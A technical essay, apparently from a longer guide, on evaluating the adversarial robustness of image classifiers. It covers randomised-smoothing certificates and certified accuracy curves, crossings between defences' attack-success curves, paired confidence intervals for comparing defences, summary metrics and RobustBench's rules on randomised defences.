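Scoring each saved image with 1,000 fresh draws would settle most votes under the 30% rule and also give the single-query error rate that a user of the SEM faces. The same rule should apply to unaltered images, since the published 93.4% counts only majority votes and does not show how often a wrong label reaches 30% without an attack. Running the attack separately at eight or ten fixed budgets, on at least 1,000 images, would avoid the noisy bisection and show whether success ever falls as the budget grows. The two curves could then use the same images, with an interval given for the difference between them.

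## Certified accuracy curves for randomised smoothing

An attack gives only a lower bound on the success curve. For randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, an evaluator can also bound the curve from above by calculating each image's certified radius, within which no attack can change the label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The certified accuracy curve is a lower bound on robust accuracy at each radius.

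### The certification procedure

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure that most later work uses. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
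3. Calculate a lower confidence limit, p_lower, for the label's true probability, using a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_lower is not above one half, abstain.
5. Otherwise, return the label and the certified L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Half the distribution lies below its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

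Suppose σ is 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. Then p_lower is about 0.989 and R is about 2.29σ, or 0.57. For comparison, an L2 change of 1.0 is enough to move 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each.

If step 1 picks a label that isn't the most likely one, the procedure will almost always abstain, because that label's true probability is at most one half and p_lower will almost never exceed one half. Unlike a fixed-budget attack, the procedure needs only one run per image for the whole curve, because the image counts towards certified accuracy at every radius up to R.

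### Why the radius has this form

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. Suppose 90% of the cloud lies where the network gives the right label. The evaluator doesn't know where the other 10% lies, so they have to assume the worst arrangement, with all of it behind a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path.

A flat boundary that cuts off 10% of the cloud is 1.28σ from the centre. Once the attacker has moved the cloud that far, half of it lies beyond the boundary and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, the right label still has a majority. In general, after a change of L2 size d, the share of copies with the right label is at least

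Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where p is the share before the change and Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse for the defender. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the network than these probabilities. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, which is why smoothing worked on ImageNet when other certified defences could not handle networks that large.

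### The limit set by the number of copies

If all n copies agree, p_lower is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.001. The largest radius that the procedure can certify is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies | p_lower if all agree | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
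| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.3σ |

Ten times as many copies add only about half a σ at the lower end of the table. (Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.)

The limit shows up clearly in their CIFAR-10 results:

| σ | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
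| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 3.8 |

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy falls from 25% at a radius of 0.75 to zero at 1.0. It reaches zero because the number of noisy copies limits the largest radius the evaluator can certify, not because the classifier suddenly becomes vulnerable. With only 1,000 copies, the curve would have ended at 0.62. More noise extends the curve to larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

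### Bounds from both sides

If the norm, the images and the classifier are the same, then

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

The certificate also gives an upper limit for the success curve. At a budget r, the attack success rate cannot exceed 1 minus the ratio of certified accuracy at r to clean accuracy. For the σ = 0.25 classifier at r = 0.5, that is 1 − 42/77, or 45%. If an attack succeeded 30% of the time, the true rate would be between 30% and 45%.

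Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. Their formula for a strict lower bound subtracts about one percentage point for 500 images, which is less than the sampling error from the choice of images.

A gap between the two bounds can mean that the attack missed successful changes or that the certificate is too conservative. Cohen and colleagues examined the gap on ImageNet by running a PGD-style attack on the smoothed classifier. For images with a certified radius R, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports that the attack succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% within 2R. The true minimum distortion is therefore between R and 2R for about half the images, and the test gives no upper limit for the rest.

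The certificate can be far too cautious because it is calculated for the worst arrangement of labels. For example, suppose an "image" is a single number, 0, and the noise has σ = 1. The network gives the wrong label between −0.61 and 0.61 and the right one everywhere else. About 54% of the noisy copies land outside this band, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving the image in either direction puts even more copies outside the band, so no change to the image can alter the smoothed label.

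Ignoring the runner-up label also reduces the certified radius. The usual procedure treats all copies without the leading label as if they could share a single rival label. If the leader has a probability of 45% and no other label has more than 10%, the procedure abstains. The full formula, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the leader and its nearest rival, gives a radius of 0.58σ. Using it safely requires confidence limits that hold for all the labels at once, and dividing α among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each limit very loose.

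Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduced this problem by using the first 100 copies to merge unlikely labels into one group, which usually left three to five limits to calculate. They also argue that Voráček's earlier method divides α incorrectly, and give a counterexample to splitting it between only two labels.

Much of the gap remained, and Delattre and colleagues attribute part of it to smoothness. The worst-case network switches abruptly from one label to another, whereas a real network's scores change more gradually, especially after training on noisy images. Accounting for this brought the estimated curve closer to the attack results. The new radius is not a guarantee, because it relies on an estimate of how quickly the scores can change. For one 110-layer network trained with noise, the estimate was 19, while the simplest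 provable limit was about ten billion. Delattre and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the attack results probably overstate its robustness.

The bounds also fail if the attack and the certificate use different norms. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares robustness under L∞ attacks with L2 certified accuracy at the same numerical perturbation size. Robustness under attack was higher in every row, by up to 30 percentage points, but the paper correctly calls this only a consistency check. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with L2 norms well beyond the end of the σ = 0.25 curve.

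### The classifier in actual use

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that votes over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed classifier might use only 100 copies, so its vote can be wrong even inside the certified radius.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the right label has a true probability of 90% on the unaltered image, which gives a radius of 0.32. The table shows the worst case as the attacker approaches that radius:

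| L2 size of the change | Copies with the right label | Chance that a 100-copy vote is wrong, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | almost 0% |
| 0.20 | 69% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 53% | 23% |
| 0.32 | 50% | 46% |

An attacker who can retry could therefore succeed inside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' prediction method is safer because it uses Hung and Fithian's test to abstain when the lead is too small. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a label needs at least 67 votes in a two-way contest. But at a distance of 0.25 the method would abstain almost nine times in ten, so an attacker could still stop it from giving an answer. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An evaluator should say whether an abstention counts as a success for the attacker, since it counts as a failure of the defence when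 certified accuracy is calculated.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) defined attack success for the deployed classifier. An altered image is adversarial "of level P_a" if, with probability at least P_a, the vote's label for it differs from the ideal classifier's label for the original. For a level of 80% and a vote over 100 copies, about 54% of copies must be misclassified, which puts the altered image at least 0.1σ beyond the ideal decision boundary.

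Three black-box attacks were tested on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries each. The average distortions were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. This is weak evidence of how conservative the certificates are, because the attacks had access only to labels. Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded on more than half its images within twice the certified radius, although the noise levels were different.

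Maho and colleagues also found that voting over fewer copies made the defence more robust to all three attacks, even though large certified radii require many copies. Noisy votes cause errors in the bisection these attacks use. An attack designed for noisy answers, such as PopSkipJump, might remove much of the advantage, so the result is weak evidence for using fewer copies.

### Average certified radius

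Many papers reduce the certified curve to one number, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero and equals the area under the curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric.

Two classifiers are compared on a test set with two equally common classes, at noise level σ = 1. One gives every image the same label, so it is always right on half the images and always wrong on the other half. The other gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

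| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, same label for everything | Average radius, 90% of copies right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, the useless classifier scores about 1.9 and the useful one about 1.3. Near-certainty on easy images can raise the average radius a lot, because increasing an image's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to its radius as increasing it from 50% to 76%.

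To show that this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues trained a network to exploit it. They discarded hard images during training, showed the network easy ones more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those. The table compares it on CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5, with ordinary training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by average radius:

| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
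|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Their network has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but the average radius does not show the accuracy lost to achieve those gains.

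Some researchers recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the resulting curve combines results from several classifiers. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the 83% at r = 0 comes from σ = 0.12 and the 14% at r = 1.5 from σ = 1.00, and no single classifier achieves both. For comparisons that hold for any number of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues suggest plotting the distribution of p_A, estimated from about 100,000 copies per image. If, at every threshold from 50% to 100%, one classifier has a larger share of images with p_A above the threshold, it is better however many copies are used.

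### Cheaper certificates

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so their 500 images needed about 15 hours. Using fewer copies for easy images can save time. So can reusing results from a closely related classifier, as *RRISE* (2026) notes in its survey of faster methods. Both methods still rely on sampling for each image.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) moves the heavy sampling to a calibration stage before the classifier is used, with 20,000 copies in the more demanding versions. Each new image then needs only one pass through the network, but the method limits the error rate averaged over images and no longer guarantees each certificate separately. That may be enough for a curve, which is itself an average, but not for someone who needs to rely on the answer for one image.

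*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. The paper claims that this makes certification nearly ten times as fast and gives much higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 3.0 is 76.1% with one type of noise, against 29.2% for the best earlier method listed. Such a large improvement needs an independent check, because a linear approximation can miss changes in the real network. An evaluator could attack the same smoothed classifier on the same images, within the same L1 radius. If accuracy under attack fell below 76.1% by more than sampling error, the certificates would be wrong.

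## Comparing defences across attack strengths

Which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the perturbation budget. Suppose an attack on defence A succeeds on 10% of images at 2/255 and 80% at 8/255, while an attack on defence B succeeds on 30% and 55%. A does better at the smaller budget and B at the larger one. If both success rates rise linearly between these budgets, the curves cross near 4.7/255, where both attacks succeed 41% of the time. An evaluator who tests only at 4/255 would report an advantage of five percentage points for A. At 5/255, B would be ahead by 2.5 points.

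### Crossings in real results

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting whole curves so that conclusions would not depend on one chosen budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed how much the choice can matter. They ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. The table gives the share of all test images that each network got wrong under attack:

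| L∞ budget | Adversarial training | KW (trained with a "robust loss") | MMR + AT (wide margins plus adversarial training) | MMR-UNIV (wide margins in two norms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training performs best of the four defences at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and worst at 8/255. Under linear interpolation, its curve crosses KW's at about 2/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10.

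Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at more budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. For any two disjoint sets of budgets, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers where one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second. An evaluator who tests at 2, 4 and 8/255 could therefore miss a reversal at 3/255.

A true success curve never falls as the perturbation budget grows, so we can often rule out a hidden crossing between two measured budgets. If the success rate against A at 4/255 is no higher than the rate against B at 2/255, A must be at least as robust as B at every budget in between.

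A crossing matters only if it lies near the budgets a user cares about. Dong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD-AT and TRADES. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both networks were designed for 8/255, where TRADES was clearly ahead, so someone worried about changes up to that size could ignore this crossing.

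### Randomised defences in the 2019 benchmark

Dong and colleagues tested 16 defences with 15 attacks, counting three methods twice, once as white-box attacks and once as transfer attacks. They tested eight of the defences on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the other eight on 1,000 ImageNet images. Researchers have developed much stronger attacks since 2019, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

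Three of the defences were random. RSE (random self-ensemble), tested on CIFAR-10, adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. The two ImageNet defences were the random resizing and padding of Xie's team and RandMix, which randomly reduces the number of colour values. The table compares RSE's accuracy at 8/255 with that of the two adversarially trained networks:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | RSE | PGD-AT | TRADES |
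|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.1% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| BIM | Gradients | 23.5% | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| BIM | A substitute network | 60.0% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| NES | Output scores | 79.7% | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| SPSA | Output scores | 78.7% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| NATTACK | Output scores | 48.6% | 48.6% | 55.8% |

RSE ranks first against NES and SPSA but last against white-box BIM. The attack success rate against RSE is 7% for NES and 73% for BIM. The median perturbation was about 75/255 for NES and 4.6/255 for BIM, so NES missed perturbations far smaller than the ones it found.

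Dong and colleagues think that RSE's random predictions made the gradient estimates of NES and SPSA useless. The attack settings support this. Like ZOO, both methods divide a small difference in scores by a tiny step, here 0.002, which multiplies any noise in the scores by 500. NATTACK learns a normal distribution of altered images likely to fool the model instead of estimating a gradient. Its samples spread much further from the image, so the noise probably matters less. NATTACK was far more effective against RSE than NES or SPSA were, although all three had the same limit of 20,000 queries.

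The ImageNet results for the randomised defences appear only as curves. RandMix and random resizing and padding had higher accuracy than the other methods in most tests with score-based and decision-based attacks. An adversarially trained network with denoising layers was the best defence under white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced random resizing and padding to 0% accuracy with a white-box attack, so its good results against score-based and decision-based attacks are weak evidence of robustness.

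These results also make black-box attacks less useful as a check on white-box ones. For most defences, a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack suggests that the gradients are misleading. But Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed. If NES fails against a randomised defence, the white-box result could still greatly overstate the defence's robustness.

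The white-box figure for RSE may be too high. Dong and colleagues averaged gradients for the randomised defences, but their list of settings omits the number of draws. They also used the same settings for every defence, including only 20 iterations for BIM. Carlini and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks at 8/255 may need 100 or even 1,000 iterations to converge.

### Success against attack strength

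Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy, or attack success, against attack strength at a fixed perturbation budget. They measured strength in iterations for white-box attacks and in queries for black-box ones. On CIFAR-10 they fixed the budget at 8/255 under L∞ and 1.0 under L2. Two defences could again swap ranks, this time as the number of iterations grew.

Carlini and colleagues compare a defence whose accuracy drops to zero after 10 iterations with one that takes 100 iterations to reach zero, and call the second more resistant to the attack. The difference matters if each iteration requires a query to a service that limits queries. It matters much less if the attacker has a copy of the model, because there are, in their view, few realistic cases in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Against a white-box attacker, the important part of the curve is the level at which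 it flattens out.

A randomised defence needs both curves because its success curve can change with the number of draws per gradient. Suppose A is randomised, B is not, and the original curve for A came from an attack with one draw per gradient. The evaluator now fixes the budget at 4/255 and adds draws:

| Draws per gradient | Success rate against A | Success rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
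| 5 | 42% | 38% |
| 20 | 48% | 38% |
| 40 | 48% | 38% |

Averaging doesn't change the results for B, because its gradient is the same every time. Against A, the success rate rises by 15 points and then levels off at 20 draws. If it rises by 15 points at the other budgets too, the success rate against A becomes 25% at 2/255 and 95% at 8/255, and the crossing with B moves from 4.7/255 to about 2.7/255. The first curve alone doesn't show that A's advantage at 4/255 came from a weak attack.

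Extra draws may not raise attack success equally at every perturbation budget. At very small budgets, even a perfect attack may fool few images, and at very large ones a noisy gradient may be good enough, so extra draws could matter most in between. It is safer to plot attack success against the number of draws at two or three budgets than to assume that 20 draws are enough at all of them because they were enough at one. The evaluator should also vary the number of iterations, since the success of an attack with too few steps can level off as draws increase.

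A flat strength curve shows only that strengthening the same attack doesn't help. A redesigned attack may still do much better, as one did against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each condition below prevents a particular error:

| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same images, norm and success rule | An easier test looks like a better defence |
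| Attacks adapted to each defence and run until they stop improving | A failed attack looks like robustness |
| Equal cost, or the cost stated | Unequal effort changes the ranking |
| Best attack counted for each image | A defence with several weaknesses gets credit for each attack that misses some of them |
| Clean accuracy shown | A low success rate hides mistakes made without an attack |
| Interval for the paired difference | A lucky choice of images or draws looks like a real advantage |

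The attack success rate for each defence covers only the images that the defence classified correctly before the attack, so two defences tested on the same set may be scored on different images. If one defence misclassifies most of the difficult photographs, its rate covers mainly easy ones. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to images that both defences classify correctly, or compare robust accuracy over the whole test set.

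Attacks need to account for how each defence works. Dong and colleagues criticise DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, for evaluating defences on adversarial examples made against undefended models. Adapting an attack can take a long time. CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) points out that BaRT, the defence that applies a random series of transformations, remained unbroken for three years. Any comparison with BaRT during that time would have been unfair to the other defence, even with the best attack then known.

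Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a randomised defence by first fixing the random numbers and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails, the attack probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall. Carlini and colleagues also say that if later work has reduced an older defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, researchers should compare new defences with the 80% figure.

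Limiting every attack to the same amount of computation can stop some attacks before they converge. If each iteration needs 20 random draws against defence A and one against defence B, a limit of 1,000 gradient evaluations allows 50 iterations against A and 1,000 against B. For white-box robustness, it is better to let both attacks converge and report how many gradient evaluations each used. An equal limit makes sense when measuring what an attacker can achieve with limited resources.

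Comparisons also depend on how an attack's computation is measured. Scionis and colleagues count passes through the model, which works well for ordinary networks. But one pass through DiffPure includes the whole clean-up, so two attacks with the same number of passes could take very different amounts of computing time.

The best attack should be chosen separately for each image, because comparing defences by their best single attack can rank them wrongly. Suppose defences A and B each classify 100 images correctly, and the evaluator uses two attacks. The first attack fools A on 50 images and the second fools it on 40 others, while both attacks fool B on the same 60 images. The best single attack succeeds on 50% of images for A and 60% for B, so A looks better. But an attacker who tries both can fool A on 90 images and B on only 60. With a randomised defence, the evaluator keeps the altered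 version of each image that has the highest estimated error probability and scores it again on fresh random draws.

When two defences differ in clean accuracy, their robust accuracy curves can cross at a different perturbation size from their success curves. If A classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly and B 70%, the robust accuracy curves cross at about 5.9/255 and the success curves at 4.7/255. At 5/255, the attack succeeds on 45% of the images that A originally classified correctly and 42.5% of those that B did, but A still classifies more of the whole test set correctly, by 47% to 40%. Both measures are valid, but a paper that reports only one of them can mislead readers about which defence to use.

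### Intervals for the difference

An image that is hard to attack under one defence is often hard to attack under the other, so comparing results image by image gives a more precise estimate of the difference in attack success.

Suppose defences A and B are deterministic and both classify the same 1,000 images correctly. At one budget, attacks fool both defences on 350 images, only A on 80, only B on 50 and neither on 520. The attack success rates are therefore 43% against A and 40% against B. If we treat these as results from separate sets of images, the difference is 3 points with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 7.3, so it is unclear which defence is better.

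For a paired interval, the evaluator scores an image as 1 if the attack fools only A, −1 if it fools only B and 0 otherwise. The average score is still 3 points. If b is the number of images on which only A fails, c the number on which only B fails and M the number of images, then

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/M) / M

Here the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. The same data now give reasonable evidence that B is better at this budget.

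With randomised defences, each image contributes the difference between two estimated error probabilities. For N draws per image,

variance = Var(p_A − p_B)/M + E[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(M·N)

where p_A and p_B are an image's error probabilities under the two defences. Pairing reduces the first term when the same images are difficult for both attacks. It doesn't reduce the second, because the two defences use separate random numbers. For example, suppose the error probabilities for each defence are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.7. With 1,000 images, the standard errors are:

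| Draws per image | Different images for each defence | Same images, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 points | 1.96 points |
| 10 | 1.41 points | 0.91 points |
| 100 | 1.30 points | 0.73 points |

One draw per image measures a single success rate efficiently when there are many images, but it loses most of the benefit of pairing. With 100 draws per image, pairing helps as much as testing about three times as many images, and the extra draws usually take far less computation than new attacks.

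To show that two curves cross, an evaluator needs an interval for their difference that is entirely below zero at one budget and one that is entirely above zero at another. Uncertainty in the difference also makes the location of the crossing uncertain. In the opening example, the difference changes by 7.5 points per brightness step, so a standard error of 1.1 points near the crossing corresponds to a standard error of about 0.15/255 in the crossing's location.

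These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of images and the random draws. They can't correct for an attack that works better on one defence than on the other. They also apply only to the two trained models compared, so a claim that one training method is better than another requires several networks trained with each method.

### What single-number summaries leave out

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, and the choice of measure can change which defence looks better. The next table uses the original curves for A and B, assuming that both start at zero and continue in a straight line beyond 8/255 until they reach 100%. The average success rate is the area under the success curve divided by the largest budget included.

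| Summary | A | B | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 2/255 | 10% | 30% | A |
| Success rate at 8/255 | 80% | 55% | B |
| Median distortion | 5.4/255 | 6.8/255 | B |
| Average success rate up to 6/255 | 24% | 31% | A |
| Average success rate up to 8/255 | 35.0% | 35.6% | A, narrowly |
| Average success rate up to 10/255 | 46% | 40% | B |

Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a single perturbation budget, but the evaluator still has to choose an upper limit on perturbation size. In this example, moving that limit past about 8.2/255 changes which defence ranks first.

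Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, criticise all three kinds of summary. Success rates depend heavily on the budget. Some papers report success at a fixed budget and others report the median distortion, so readers cannot compare their results. The area under the robust accuracy curve depends on clean accuracy. If two defences had identical success curves but clean accuracies of 90% and 70%, the ratio of their areas would be 9 to 7. Dividing each area by clean accuracy would make them equal, but would hide that the second defence makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

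In the 2019 benchmark, median distortion and accuracy at a fixed perturbation size rank two defences differently. Under BIM, RSE had a slightly higher median distortion than the certified defence Convex (0.018 against 0.016), but its accuracy at 8/255 was lower (23.5% against 34.3%). Dong and colleagues took the median over all test images, so it marks the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. RSE started from a clean accuracy of 86.1% and Convex from 66.3%. By the time each had fallen to 50%, the attack had fooled about 42% of the images RSE originally got right, compared with 25% for Convex. RSE's higher median therefore comes from its better clean accuracy.

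Median distortion is also harder to interpret for a randomised defence, because an image has no minimum distortion under the single-draw rule. An evaluator can report the budget at which the average success rate reaches 50%, but should not call it the median distortion.

Even under a carefully designed area score, two defences can score about the same but differ widely in accuracy at the budget a user needs. Scionis and colleagues found that the L2 curves of two CIFAR-10 defences, labelled C9 and C19, cross at a budget above the standard 0.5. At 0.5, AutoAttack left C19 with 71.1% accuracy and C9 with 58.9%. Scionis and colleagues' area-based index nevertheless puts C9 slightly ahead, at 60.4 compared with 59.5. C19 is the better choice for someone concerned about changes up to 0.5. They advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

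### One budget or a whole curve

Testing at a single budget takes less computation than testing at several, and it makes results easy to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack at a fixed budget for each norm. *RobustBench* aims for the most accurate robustness estimate possible with a reasonable amount of computation. A fixed budget also suits a defence that claims robustness only up to a stated limit. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack exceeding the limit may reveal something useful but doesn't disprove the claim.

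Crossings may also be uncommon above the standard budget. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences that changed order there, out of 235 possible pairs within their sets of 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. But rankings often changed elsewhere on the curve, and the C9 and C19 result shows that a reversal beyond the standard budget can also happen under L2.

Standard budgets have other drawbacks. Risse and colleagues know of no stated reasons for the usual choices. Of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. A designer who trains and tests at the same budget may also overfit to it by moving the decision boundary just beyond that distance. For networks trained at a budget of 0.1 on two sets of small greyscale images, the robustness curves changed slope near 0.1, which Risse and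 colleagues consider a possible sign of this overfitting. A test at 0.1 alone could not have revealed the change in slope. Testing at one budget also cannot show whether attack success eventually approaches 100%.

If a classifier is not randomised, one run of an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve of attack success against perturbation size, so there is little reason to report only one point. Measuring a randomised defence at ten perturbation sizes generally takes about ten times as much computation as measuring it at one.

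A reasonable compromise is to choose the main budget from the expected threat, before seeing any results, and use most of the computing time there. The evaluator might attack 1,000 images at that budget, 250 at half of it, 250 at twice it and 100 at a budget large enough to erase the picture. That makes 1,600 attacks, compared with 10,000 for a full curve with ten budgets. With 250 images, the standard error of a success rate is at most 3.2 points, which is small enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the opening example.

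### Leaderboard rules for randomised defences

RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness when they classify an image, classifiers whose gradients are zero, or classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input. All three rules are still in the project's description in a June 2026 copy on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. According to the description, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It exempts defences with concrete proofs, such as randomised smoothing, from this criticism, but doesn't say that the leaderboard ranks them.

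AutoAttack has its own leaderboard, which Francesco Croce, one of the attack's designers, maintains alongside RobustBench's. According to RobustBench, changes to one also appear on the other, subject to the three restrictions. The AutoAttack software has a version for randomised defences, so an evaluator can run the attack even though the result can't be ranked on the leaderboard. The scores may overstate robustness, because this version had almost no effect on the random-transformation defence that Sitawarin and colleagues broke with their redesigned attack.

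Excluding random defences is sensible for a leaderboard that relies on one standard attack, since such a defence could otherwise take first place simply because AutoAttack handles its noise badly. *RobustBench* leaves open loosening the restrictions later, and the leaderboard's maintainers already welcome results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that a score may be too high. For now, designers of random defences have to arrange their own comparisons. Fixing the seed would remove the randomness, but some purifiers would probably still break the rule against optimisation loops.
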